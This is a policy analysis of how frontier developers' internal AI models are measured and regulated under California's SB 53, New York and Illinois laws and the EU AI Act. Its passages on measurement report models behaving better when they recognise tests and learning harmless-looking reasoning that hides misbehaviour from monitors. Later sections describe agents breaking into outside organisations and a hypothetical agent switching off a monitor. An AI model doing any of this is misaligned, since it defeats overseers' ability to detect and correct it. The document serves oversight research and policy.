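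The size of a model's lead can also depend on the measure. In thezvi's comparison, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on AECI, or about three weeks of progress at the faster pace. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. thezvi guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and did not give it the general skills that AECI measures. If so, AECI is a poor measure of the gap that matters most for internal use. Under Greenblatt's rule, whether Anthropic had to disclose Model 2 could depend on the measure used.

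The measured pace of progress, which determines the buffer, also depends on the measure used. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check the answers. It found none on WeirdML V2, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch had little early data for that test, so it might have missed a change. But a regulator who relied on WeirdML alone would have seen no reason to shorten the reporting interval.

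**Models that recognise tests.** A model that can tell when someone is testing it may behave better than it would in real work, and this is a particular problem for measures that people compare over time. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share $p$ of tempting situations when it thinks they are real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share $a$ of the tests, the measured rate is

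$$m = p(1-a).$$

With $p$ at 10%, a model that recognises half the tests will appear to misbehave 5% of the time. If its successor has the same $p$ but recognises 90% of the tests, the measured rate falls to 1%. A quarterly chart would show a fivefold improvement, even though the model had only become better at spotting tests.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. thezvi thinks the awareness is also more damaging than Anthropic acknowledges, because a dangerously misaligned model would have the most reason to behave well in tests. Companies could publish an estimate of $a$ beside each result and check the result against logs of real internal work. Logs help only if someone examines them, and Anthropic found its three break-ins at outside organisations only in a retrospective review.

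Surveys that ask staff to estimate their own productivity take little effort and cover work that no benchmark includes. But a survey of 16 people has a large margin of error. If the 16 had been a random sample and had all answered no to a question, up to about 17% of the whole staff could still have answered yes, at the 95% confidence level. The people a company surveys may also differ from their colleagues, for example by using AI more.

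The wording of survey questions also matters. Delaney and colleagues want companies to specify whether they mean that AI makes a person work faster or that it is more like having extra coworkers. Ten extra coworkers can't finish a task in a tenth of the time if each step depends on the one before. Delaney and colleagues also suggest recording how long people spend on each question, as a sign of how much thought they gave it. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic's staff reported a mean fourfold gain in productivity with Mythos Preview, a third of the gain reported in the informal polls for a newer model by October.

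Spending and computing records avoid these problems but have others. The hundredfold rise in the share of OpenAI's computing power devoted to AI-written internal code could have been from 0.1% to 10% or from 0.01% to 1%, which would have very different implications for oversight. The figure also doesn't show how much of the code was useful. Controlled comparisons, in which people, AI models and mixed teams do the same research tasks, are more informative, but a company could hardly run a large one every quarter.

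Once a company knows which figures a regulator will look at, it may improve the figures without reducing the risk. thezvi raises this concern about Anthropic's alignment tests, and Claude raised it too in a review of the misalignment assessment in Anthropic's report. This can happen without anyone cheating. If staff change the training whenever a test gives a bad result and stop when it gives a good one, they will tend to select models that pass that test.

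The models' written reasoning is especially vulnerable. Delaney and colleagues mention at least two incidents in which Anthropic accidentally trained models in a way that could reward them for how their reasoning looked. The incidents affected Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic was unsure how much the incident involving Mythos Preview had changed that model's reasoning. A model trained this way may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning while behaving as before. Monitoring would then find fewer problems, and a report would show an improvement.

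Companies can also influence the figures by choosing what to count. A company required to report every failure in tests that tempt a model to misbehave could lower the number by running fewer tests, so its report should also give the number of tests. Delaney and colleagues would have companies explain why they left out any listed kind of evidence, which would make it harder to quietly drop a measure when its results became unfavourable. Some tests should also be kept out of training and the published list, or they will gradually become less useful.

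Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators can later use their written reports against them. This argument is more convincing for false statements than for a selective choice of tests, since a report on selected tests may contain nothing false. They acknowledge that outsiders cannot confirm much of a report without access to the internal models and the systems around them. A regulator that could draw its own random sample of a company's agent logs would have at least one set of figures that the company had not selected.

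## California's SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws

Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large AI developers to report to the state on the risks of the models they use internally, whether or not they release them. Similar laws in New York and Illinois start to apply in 2027.

### What SB 53 requires

*Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) applies to "frontier developers", which have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Most of its duties about internal use apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above \$500 million in the previous calendar year. A company with no products, such as Safe Superintelligence, could therefore use a very powerful model for years without having to send the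 state any summaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan's definition, based on research spending, could cover such a company.

Part of the law is release-based. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, and a system card can serve as the report. To "deploy" means to make a model available to a third party, so a developer doesn't have to publish a report for a model that only its staff use. The law's other duties can still apply to such a model.

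A large developer must publish a safety framework, review it at least once a year and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and how it protects unreleased weights. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over \$1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

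The framework must also describe how the company reviews its safeguards when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". The law sets no standard for the safeguards to meet. A company could face a penalty for skipping a thorough review it had promised, but it would have few commitments to breach if it had promised very little.

A large developer must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Summaries are due every three months, but the developer can choose "another reasonable schedule" by notifying OES in writing, without needing its approval.

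Developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
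- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

Only the last of these can apply before anyone is harmed. If a thief copied the weights of a company's best unreleased model, the company would not have to report the theft under this law until someone was hurt. The penalties section also mentions only large developers, so a smaller one apparently risks no fine for failing to report.

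The law also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not retaliate against them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and share them with officers and directors every quarter. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower statute to report violations of law, but a company can have a dangerous model without breaking any law.

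### What the state can do with the summaries

California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) coordinates the state's response to disasters. The publication Transformer reported in July that a single AI Science Advisor at OES was responsible for reviewing the companies' risk assessments. Only staff with a specific need to know may see the assessments, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request.

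The law lets OES and the attorney general send incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. That provision doesn't mention the internal-use summaries. The law doesn't expressly forbid OES to share them, but a cautious official might well decide not to. OES must also publish an annual report from 2027, but the law requires it to cover only critical safety incidents. In a year with no reportable incidents, the report could be empty even if every summary described growing danger.

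OES cannot order a company to change its safeguards or stop using a model. However, the attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to send a summary, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own framework. The penalty is at most \$1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the threshold. Transformer's conclusion that oversight is strictly voluntary therefore goes a little too far.

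### How the summaries became confidential

An earlier version of SB 53 would have made assessments of internal risks public. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis*, from late August 2025, lists a section of the bill on "internal use assessment publication". Companies fiercely opposed publication, according to Transformer, and the public assessments became confidential summaries during negotiations.

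The change was one of many that lawmakers made to address opposition to the bill. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an official analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection dated 11 September, lists them. Lawmakers dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from \$10 million to \$1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from \$100 million to \$500 million. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and made some kinds of incident reportable only if they cause actual harm. The amendments were published only the week before, and the committee warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions.

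These cuts weakened safeguards that could have partly compensated for one another. Confidential summaries would worry outsiders less if an auditor checked them, and a lack of audits would matter less if contractors who tested the models could safely report problems. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) also criticises the late amendments for narrowing who qualifies for protection. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 29 September and later said that it "does a little, not enough", according to *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025).

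### New York and Illinois

New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. Its provisions on internal use, including the quarterly summaries, are nearly identical to California's. Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. All three laws use a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*.

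| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 2027 | 1 January 2027, with the framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Must developers register? | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Not a main feature of the law |
| Independent audits | None | None | Annual, for large developers |
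| Who can act | Attorney general can sue | Department of Financial Services can issue regulations | Attorney general can sue, for up to \$1 million at first and \$3 million for later violations |

New York's power to issue regulations may be the most useful difference. The Department of Financial Services could specify what a quarterly summary must contain, whereas California's law gives OES no such power. New York may protect whistleblowers less. Mondaq lists whistleblower protection as a feature of all three laws, but Kwon and Casper found none when they went through the RAISE Act section by section.

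The Illinois audits will give outsiders the first compulsory check on whether a developer does what it has promised. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) notes that New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. The Illinois auditors will measure each company against its own framework rather than a common standard, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that disclosure to the state and whistleblower duties begin in January 2027, a year before the audits.

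OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and published a governance framework designed to fit all three laws. Large developers will probably follow the strictest rule on each point instead of running three systems. If so, developers in California will in practice work to a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, though the three laws may define incidents differently.

### One model, retrained monthly and never released

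Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in laws on internal models. The laws' scope is unclear, assessments happen at fixed points although the systems keep changing, and regulators know only what companies tell them.

Suppose that in January a large developer builds a research agent that writes training code and runs experiments. At the start of every month, staff retrain the agent on the company's own code and on records of the agent's past work. The company never releases it.

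Under the California and New York laws, the company has to review its safeguards when it decides to use the agent "extensively". Neither law defines the word, which could refer to the number of users, the length of use or how much the company relies on the results. If 10 engineers use the agent in January, 50 in March and 500 in June, the company may never make a single decision to use it extensively. The company could also classify all of this use as development, since it is still training the agent.

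This problem affects the quarterly summaries less, because SB 53 uses the word "extensively" only in the clause on reviews. The summaries cover assessments of risk from any internal use, so the company would still have to send one if it had assessed the agent.

The computing threshold could also be hard to apply. SB 53 counts later training towards the total, so a company cannot avoid the law by splitting one large training run into smaller ones. Suppose the agent started with $9 \times 10^{25}$ operations and each retraining added $2 \times 10^{24}$. It would become a frontier model at the sixth retraining, in July, without any visible change. Only the company could calculate the total.

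New York's law covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. A public chatbot would almost certainly have users there, but a company might build and run the research agent entirely elsewhere.

Kwon and Casper suggest defining coverage by what a system does, such as whether it performs work the company relies on or has access to sensitive infrastructure. That definition would clearly include the agent, but regulators would depend on the company to describe the agent's work honestly. A threshold based on the total computing power used to run the agent would be easier to check, though it might include a harmless system that runs constantly and miss a dangerous one that runs rarely.

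By December, the agent has existed in twelve versions, and the company has sent four summaries at fixed points in the year. If each summary describes only the current version, eight versions go unreported. One of them might have misbehaved badly before the next retraining replaced it. The company might also have split the agent into several variants, each with its own permissions.

Under these laws, the company largely decides which changes are important. Suppose its framework requires a new assessment whenever a retraining improves the agent's research ability by at least 5%, and each retraining improves it by 4%. After eleven retrainings the agent is $1.04^{11} \approx 1.54$ times as good, but none of them required an assessment. Comparing each version with the last one the company assessed would solve this particular problem, because the total improvement after the second retraining would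 be about 8%, which is above the threshold.

SB 53 requires companies to explain when a modified model needs new disclosures. But these disclosures accompany a deployment, so the requirement does not cover an agent that the company never deploys.

Kwon and Casper propose adding triggers, such as evidence of sophisticated deception or use in a new high-stakes task. They also suggest that companies keep records of every modification for regulators to inspect. With such records, an Illinois auditor who visited once a year could reconstruct all twelve versions of the agent. Keeping the records would cost the company more, and the auditor would need enough expertise to understand them.

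An internal agent doesn't generate the complaints and news stories that tell outsiders when a public model is faulty. If the company's summaries describe the agent as a closely supervised coding assistant, OES has no underlying data to check that description against. New York's register would show that the company was a frontier developer, but not that the agent existed.

Suppose in September the agent switches off a monitor to finish a task, and nobody is hurt. Under SB 53, the company has to report this only if the agent used deception and materially increased catastrophic risk, and the company initially judges both points itself. An engineer who notices may not have a job that qualifies for the special whistleblower protection. From 2028, an Illinois auditor could examine the company's compliance, but might find no breach if the company had not committed in its framework to checking the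 monitor.

Closing the information gap would do the most to make the other two gaps manageable. A regulator who could inspect the agent's logs would soon see that 500 engineers depended on it and that staff had retrained it eleven times. A precise definition of "extensively" would help little if nobody outside the company could tell whether the agent met it.

### What the first year showed

There are still no official figures on how well SB 53 works. The first annual report from OES is not due until 2027, and the summaries are secret. After the law took effect, Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* reported that OES had not yet released its official reporting system and was giving out contact details in the meantime.

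The most detailed outside study, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), led by Scott Singer for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, appeared on 10 November. It describes a year in which hypothetical risks became documented ones, as models exploited unknown software flaws and accessed outside databases without permission. Ziosi and colleagues consider SB 53 a critical first step. They say the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify the companies' claims.

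SB 53 requires no independent check on the summaries, so the verification half is still unfinished. Ziosi and colleagues want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They leave open some basic questions of implementation, such as how much detail a framework should contain and how officials should sort incident reports. Several contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or OES, so the group has unusual expertise but is not fully independent of the companies and the office it writes about.

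California's case against OpenAI suggests that companies may leave much out of their public disclosures. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, in its complaint, the state alleges more than 80 losses of control and says OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of them. The rest may include minor cases, and OpenAI may have told OES about some of them in confidence. Still, the state says it learned the larger number through an investigation, and even the Hugging Face break-in was probably not reportable under SB 53.

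Even a timely report might have been hard to follow up. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that the state laws do not specify what investigation must follow an incident or what evidence a developer must keep. For example, the reporting rules did not require OpenAI to save the agents' messages it erased in July.

Governor Newsom ordered a review of SB 53 on 18 September, less than nine months after it took effect. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked for advice on placing independent verifiers inside AI companies, checking companies' filings, and requiring companies to report loss-of-control incidents. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. According to the governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that the state set baseline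 standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Under the recommendations, the state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes further measures that would help with the research agent. Companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical incident and would disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. The state might also assign auditors to companies so that they would not depend on those companies for work. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies.

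The legislature would have to turn these recommendations into law. California has already created a framework for certifying independent verifiers, but the state has until 1 May 2027 to publish the application criteria, so it will be some time before a certified verifier can inspect anything.

### The case for light duties

Supporters of SB 53 can reasonably argue that lawmakers did not know enough in 2025 to write detailed safety standards. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A standard from early 2025 might have required companies to keep running benchmarks that models have since saturated. Ziosi and colleagues call this difficulty an "evidence dilemma" because acting too soon may entrench bad policies, but waiting may leave the public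 exposed.

The law's regular reporting also has an advantage over a single test at release. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* praises the annual updates, quarterly summaries and incident reports as a continuous feedback loop. Even a vague quarterly summary makes someone at the company responsible for writing down what its internal models could do, and the ban on materially false statements gives that person a reason to be careful.

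Confidentiality also has benefits. Detailed public summaries could help thieves, malicious employees and competitors, and companies may be more candid in a document that the public will not read. The legislature also found, in the text of the law, that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. But these reasons, like those for Anthropic's redactions, do not justify secrecy from a qualified auditor. Kwon and Casper note that regulators of banks, nuclear plants and medicines already check sensitive information without publishing it.

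Heavy duties would burden both developers and the state. If the rules treated every experiment as a regulated deployment, researchers might avoid useful work, including safety research. The state would also need more staff. Suppose five developers each sent OES a report as long as Anthropic's 186-page risk report every quarter. OES's adviser would receive 3,720 pages a year, about 15 every working day. One person could read that much but could hardly check it. The workload may also grow quickly. Mondaq cites projections of about 30 models above the computing threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

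The cost argument is weaker for the largest developers. They already write safety frameworks, and Anthropic publishes long reports voluntarily. Keeping a log of modifications and attaching the main test results would add little to what a company with billions of dollars in revenue already spends on testing.

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said in February that it was too soon to judge the law and predicted that audits could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Starting lightly and adding duties later is a sensible plan if lawmakers learn something from the first stage. SB 53 currently makes that harder because the summaries go to OES, which has no clear authority to share them with the people who would write the next law. The legislature could fix this without revealing company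 secrets by giving OES that authority and requiring its annual report to include anonymous findings from the summaries.

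## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

SB 53 explicitly covers internal use but requires little of companies. The European Union's AI Act places heavier duties, with much larger fines, on developers of the most capable models, but lawmakers did not state clearly whether those duties apply to a model used only inside the company. The Act grew out of EU product safety law, so most of its rules apply when a company places an AI system or model on the market.

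The Hugging Face break-in, which mainly involved an unreleased model, led Andrš (2026) to ask in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* whether the Act covers such models. Andrš argues that it may, and that companies cannot assume that whatever stays in-house is out of scope. Pistillo (2025), one of Stix's co-authors on the internal deployment primer, makes the most detailed legal argument in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*. Pistillo calls the question open, but thinks the Act arguably covers most of the ways a frontier developer would use a model internally.

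### How an unsold model can be "placed on the market"

The Act treats models and systems separately. A system combines a model with other components, such as an interface, tools and permissions, so that people can use it or it can act. The duties about severe risks apply to models, but the clearest wording about a company's own use applies to systems. Pistillo's main argument connects the two:

1. Under Article 2, the Act applies to a provider that places an AI system on the EU market or puts one into service there. For general-purpose models, the article mentions only placing on the market.
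2. Placing on the market means making something available in the EU for the first time. This includes supplying it for use "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge.
3. Putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". A developer that gives its staff in Paris an internal coding agent seems to fit this definition.
4. Under Recital 97, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the Act, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service should count as having placed the model on the market.
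5. If the model poses systemic risk, meaning risk specific to the most advanced models, its provider must assess and mitigate that risk. The Act presumes systemic risk above $10^{25}$ training operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

A company could therefore place a model on the market without offering it to anyone. Pistillo expects most internal models at frontier developers to pass the fourth step, because a model needs tools and permissions to do much useful work.

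The main obstacle is that the same recital exempts a provider's own model from the duties if the provider uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others, and if people's rights are unaffected. This passage is probably a company's best defence, but Pistillo quotes it only in a footnote. The law firm Weil starts from it and concludes that the Act generally does not apply to models used only internally, unless either of the other two conditions fails.

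The Commission's guidelines contain the same test in reverse. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* reports that the guidelines' examples of placing a model on the market include using it internally where this affects people's rights in the EU or is essential to something the company provides to others. Pistillo cites this example to support a broad reading, but quotes only the part about internal processes.

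The two readings therefore differ less than they appear to, and a dispute would probably be about what "essential" means. If an internal model wrote most of the code behind a developer's public chatbot, a regulator could call the model essential because the company relies on it to provide the chatbot. The company could reply that its engineers used to write such code themselves and could do so again. That reply becomes less convincing as companies come to depend on their models for most of their code, as Anthropic already does.

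Neither side can easily dismiss Recital 97. EU courts use recitals to interpret a law but do not let them override its articles, a principle Pistillo applies to a different recital. A company that used this principle against step four would weaken its own defence, because step four and the defence both rely on Recital 97.

Pistillo also considers an argument that doesn't need step four. The EU's regulation on deforestation defines commercial activity to include use in a trader's own business. If the same meaning applied here, giving staff a model for their work would itself count as placing it on the market. Pistillo doubts this reading because it stretches the ordinary meaning of the phrase and leaves little difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

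A better argument is that if the Act excluded internal models altogether, it would cover an internal system built on a narrow model but not one built on a general-purpose model, which is usually more capable and could do more harm. Lawmakers probably didn't intend that. However, they chose to give general-purpose models lighter rules in some respects, so the oddity doesn't prove they meant to include internal use.

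### When research is exempt

Article 2(6) exempts AI that a company develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo reads this narrowly, as requiring science to be the only purpose both when the company builds the model and when it uses it. Under this reading, a general-purpose model that also helps the sales team would not qualify. Recital 25 separately exempts product-oriented research, but only until the company puts the result into service or places it on the market.

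The Act doesn't define scientific or product-oriented research, so Pistillo borrows definitions from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. Under REACH, scientific research means experiments under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up production in a pilot plant. In AI, scientific research might include training a small model to misbehave so that researchers can study it, or building one to learn how models work internally. Finding ways to use chips more efficiently would count as product-oriented research. So would an agent that speeds up work on the next commercial model, and that agent would not be exempt.

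Pistillo acknowledges that the comparison has limits. The Large Hadron Collider does pure science on an enormous scale, and EU data protection law counts some privately funded and applied research as scientific. Purpose can be hard to determine, since a learning method from basic research may end up in a company's next product. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) accepts that the Commission might treat even very large AI research projects as scientific. A developer could then claim the exemption for a powerful model built only to do AI research, the use that most worries Andrš.

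A second exclusion, in Article 2(8), covers research, testing and development before a company places a model or system on the market or puts it into service. Pistillo argues that this exclusion ends at first internal use, not at release. Even on that reading, if OpenAI was only training and testing its research model in July, the model may have been outside the Act while its agents were attacking another company.

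If the company does place a model on the market, its duties also cover the period well before release. According to Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025), the Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pretraining run. Two identical training runs could therefore differ in legal status, depending on whether the company later places the models on the market.

### What the Code of Practice adds

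The Act sets out in general terms the duties of companies that provide models with systemic risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published in July 2025, gives these companies a detailed way to meet those duties. Signing is voluntary. A company that doesn't sign still has to comply with the Act and must show that it does by other means, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

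The Code applies only to models the Act already covers, as Kwon and Casper point out, so it doesn't settle whether internal models are in scope. But for a covered model, internal use clearly counts as use. Delaney and colleagues note that the Code's glossary defines the term to include use by the signatory itself.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the Code. Some of its duties fall due at market entry, and others continue:

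| Due before market entry | Continues across the model's life |
|---|---|
| A full assessment of systemic risks, with safeguards if the risks are unacceptable | Lighter tests at trigger points that the company chooses and justifies |
| A Safety and Security Framework, which the company must confirm at least two weeks beforehand | A review of the Framework every 12 months after market entry, or sooner if there is reason to doubt it |
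| A detailed Model Report to the EU's AI Office | Updates to the Model Report when its conclusions may no longer hold |
| A decision on whether the risks are acceptable | The same decision before further development or use |
| | Security, monitoring after market entry, and incident reports |

The triggers for the lighter tests can be based on time, training computation, stage of development, who has access, computing power in use, or the model's tools and permissions. A company could thus run one set of tests when staff first get a model and another when the model gains permission to launch training runs. This is closer to continuous evaluation than anything in SB 53, but the company chooses the triggers.

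A company must repeat the full assessment when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety has been "materially undermined". Kwon and Casper cite two examples from the Code, access to additional tools and a rise in computing power. As under the state laws, a company could avoid an update for a long time by calling each small change immaterial.

A near miss can prompt an early review of the Framework, even if it involved another company's similar model. The incident on 26 May, when one of OpenAI's agents reached the internet, could have been a reason for a review at OpenAI and, had rivals known about it, at other companies. The AI Office would not necessarily have heard about such a review, because signatories must send it the Framework and any updates within five business days, but not every concern that prompts a review.

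**Safety margins.** The company must allow for improvements in a model after its assessment, weaknesses in the tests, and safeguards that fail. This margin is much like Greenblatt's safety buffer, but has no required size. The annual review must also consider how the company expects to develop and use its models over the next 12 months. At the faster pace METR estimated for Anthropic, those 12 months would bring about 23 months of progress at the old rate.

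A signatory may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. In principle, this could stop internal use as well as a launch. The company sets its own limits on acceptable risk, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that it must set them in advance and so can't easily relax them when a launch is near. The Code lists withholding a model from the market or recalling it as possible responses to unacceptable risk, but does not specifically mention withdrawing it from staff.

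**Use in developing other models.** A Model Report must describe how the company has used the model, including any use in developing, overseeing or evaluating models. It must also outline how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. The AI Office could therefore learn that a model had worked on its own training code while still internal, which companies don't have to disclose in system cards. But it would learn this only when the company was about to sell the model. For a model that never reaches the market, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to see mainly the Framework, which describes the company's processes in general terms.

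Signatories must guard against insider threats, both from employees who might steal or misuse a model and from models that might copy themselves to outside systems or carry out sabotage. They must maintain this protection until they publish the model's weights or securely delete them, even if they stop using the model. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

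Delaney and colleagues say that under the Code, companies must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity. Kwon and Casper say that this duty covers serious cybersecurity breaches even if the company never releases the model. If they are right and the Act covered at least one of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack, the Code would have been a better basis than SB 53 for requiring a report on it.

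Evidence can be lost or overwritten before a company knows that an incident has happened, so the Code also calls for signatories to keep records beforehand. The state laws contain no such rule.

### Code written in California for software sold in Germany

Suppose a US company has signed the Code and sells a chatbot in Europe. It has also trained, but not released, a more capable model using well over $10^{25}$ operations. Engineers in California use a coding agent built on that model to write most of an accounting program. The company sells the program, which contains no AI, in Germany.

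| Duty | Does it apply? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Full assessment and Model Report for the chatbot's model | Clearly | The company has placed that model on the EU market |
| Taking the unreleased model into account in the Framework | Clearly, for a signatory | The Framework must reflect the models a company is developing or using, as well as those it sells |
| Assessment, security and incident reports for the unreleased model | Arguably | It depends on whether the model is essential to providing the program, and on whether its use in California counts |
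| A Model Report for the unreleased model | Arguably | It is due only if the company counts as placing the model on the market |
| Rules for high-risk AI systems | No | Writing accounting software is not a listed high-risk use |
| Rules for AI systems, applied to the accounting program | No | Ordinary code does not become an AI system because AI wrote it |

The research exemption would not help the company, because the agent is making a product. The company's better defence is that the model is not essential. This would be convincing if the agent had written a few test scripts, but less so if the company could no longer maintain the program without the agent.

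Location is the harder problem for a regulator. If engineers in Dublin also used the agent, the company would fairly clearly have put it into service in the EU. If all the users were in California, a regulator might turn to another part of Article 2, which covers systems outside the EU if people in the EU use their output, as German customers do when they run the agent's code. But that provision applies to systems, while the duties on systemic risk apply to models, so the regulator would still have to show that the company had placed the model on the market. The Commission's example of an essential internal process might be enough to show this, though it is unclear how much of that process has to happen in the EU.

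The company can therefore easily strengthen its position. Weil advises US developers that want to stay outside the Act to exclude use in the EU in their contracts. A company could similarly bar its European offices from using an internal agent, but this would not change the risk of theft or sabotage in California.

The result changes if the product is the company's next AI model. The report on the new model would have to describe how the company developed it and any plans to improve it with other AI. That report might therefore mention the unreleased model, at least in outline, even if the unreleased model was not itself covered.

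### The position in December 2026

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, get access to models, order companies to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that the Commission can evaluate a model before release.

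For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be €600 million, compared with \$1 million per violation in California. Because the fine depends on the company's turnover and not on sales of the model, it could deter a company from mishandling a model that earns no revenue.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties. The office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers. Information requests and whistleblower reports could both help the office find out about internal models, which it would otherwise struggle to identify. For example, it could ask every large provider which unreleased models its European staff use.

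Lawmakers have amended the Act but left open whether it covers unreleased models. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The duties on general-purpose models still apply. Seven weeks after the amendments took effect, Andrš concluded only that unreleased models "may" be covered.

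The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta has not signed, so it is the only one of the four companies in METR's pilot that has to show compliance in some other way.

Enforcement will also depend on staff. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the AI Office has 145 employees, of whom 38 work on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more in the 2027 budget. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone. They expected only 5 to 15 companies to have systemic-risk duties, but warned that hundreds of models could pass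 the computing threshold within a few years unless the Commission updated it.

The Commission may be wary, for political reasons, of testing an uncertain reading of the Act on an American company. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American firms and threatened retaliation. The Commission could reduce the uncertainty without bringing a case by adding an internal research agent to the examples in its guidelines, although the EU's courts have the final say on what the Act means.

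## Waiting periods before internal use

No law in force sets a minimum time between the end of a model's training and its first internal use. Several people proposed such a waiting period in the second half of 2026, and Anthropic voluntarily adopted a short one. The proposed periods range from ten days to nine months, and the proposals differ on what a model may do during the wait.

### Filing a fingerprint with an auditor

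In a November 2026 post, Anna Wang proposed a waiting period for each checkpoint. The company would file the checkpoint's digital fingerprint with an auditor, and for a fixed number of days afterwards, staff could use the checkpoint only for safety testing. Wang would start with 10 days and perhaps raise the period to 90.

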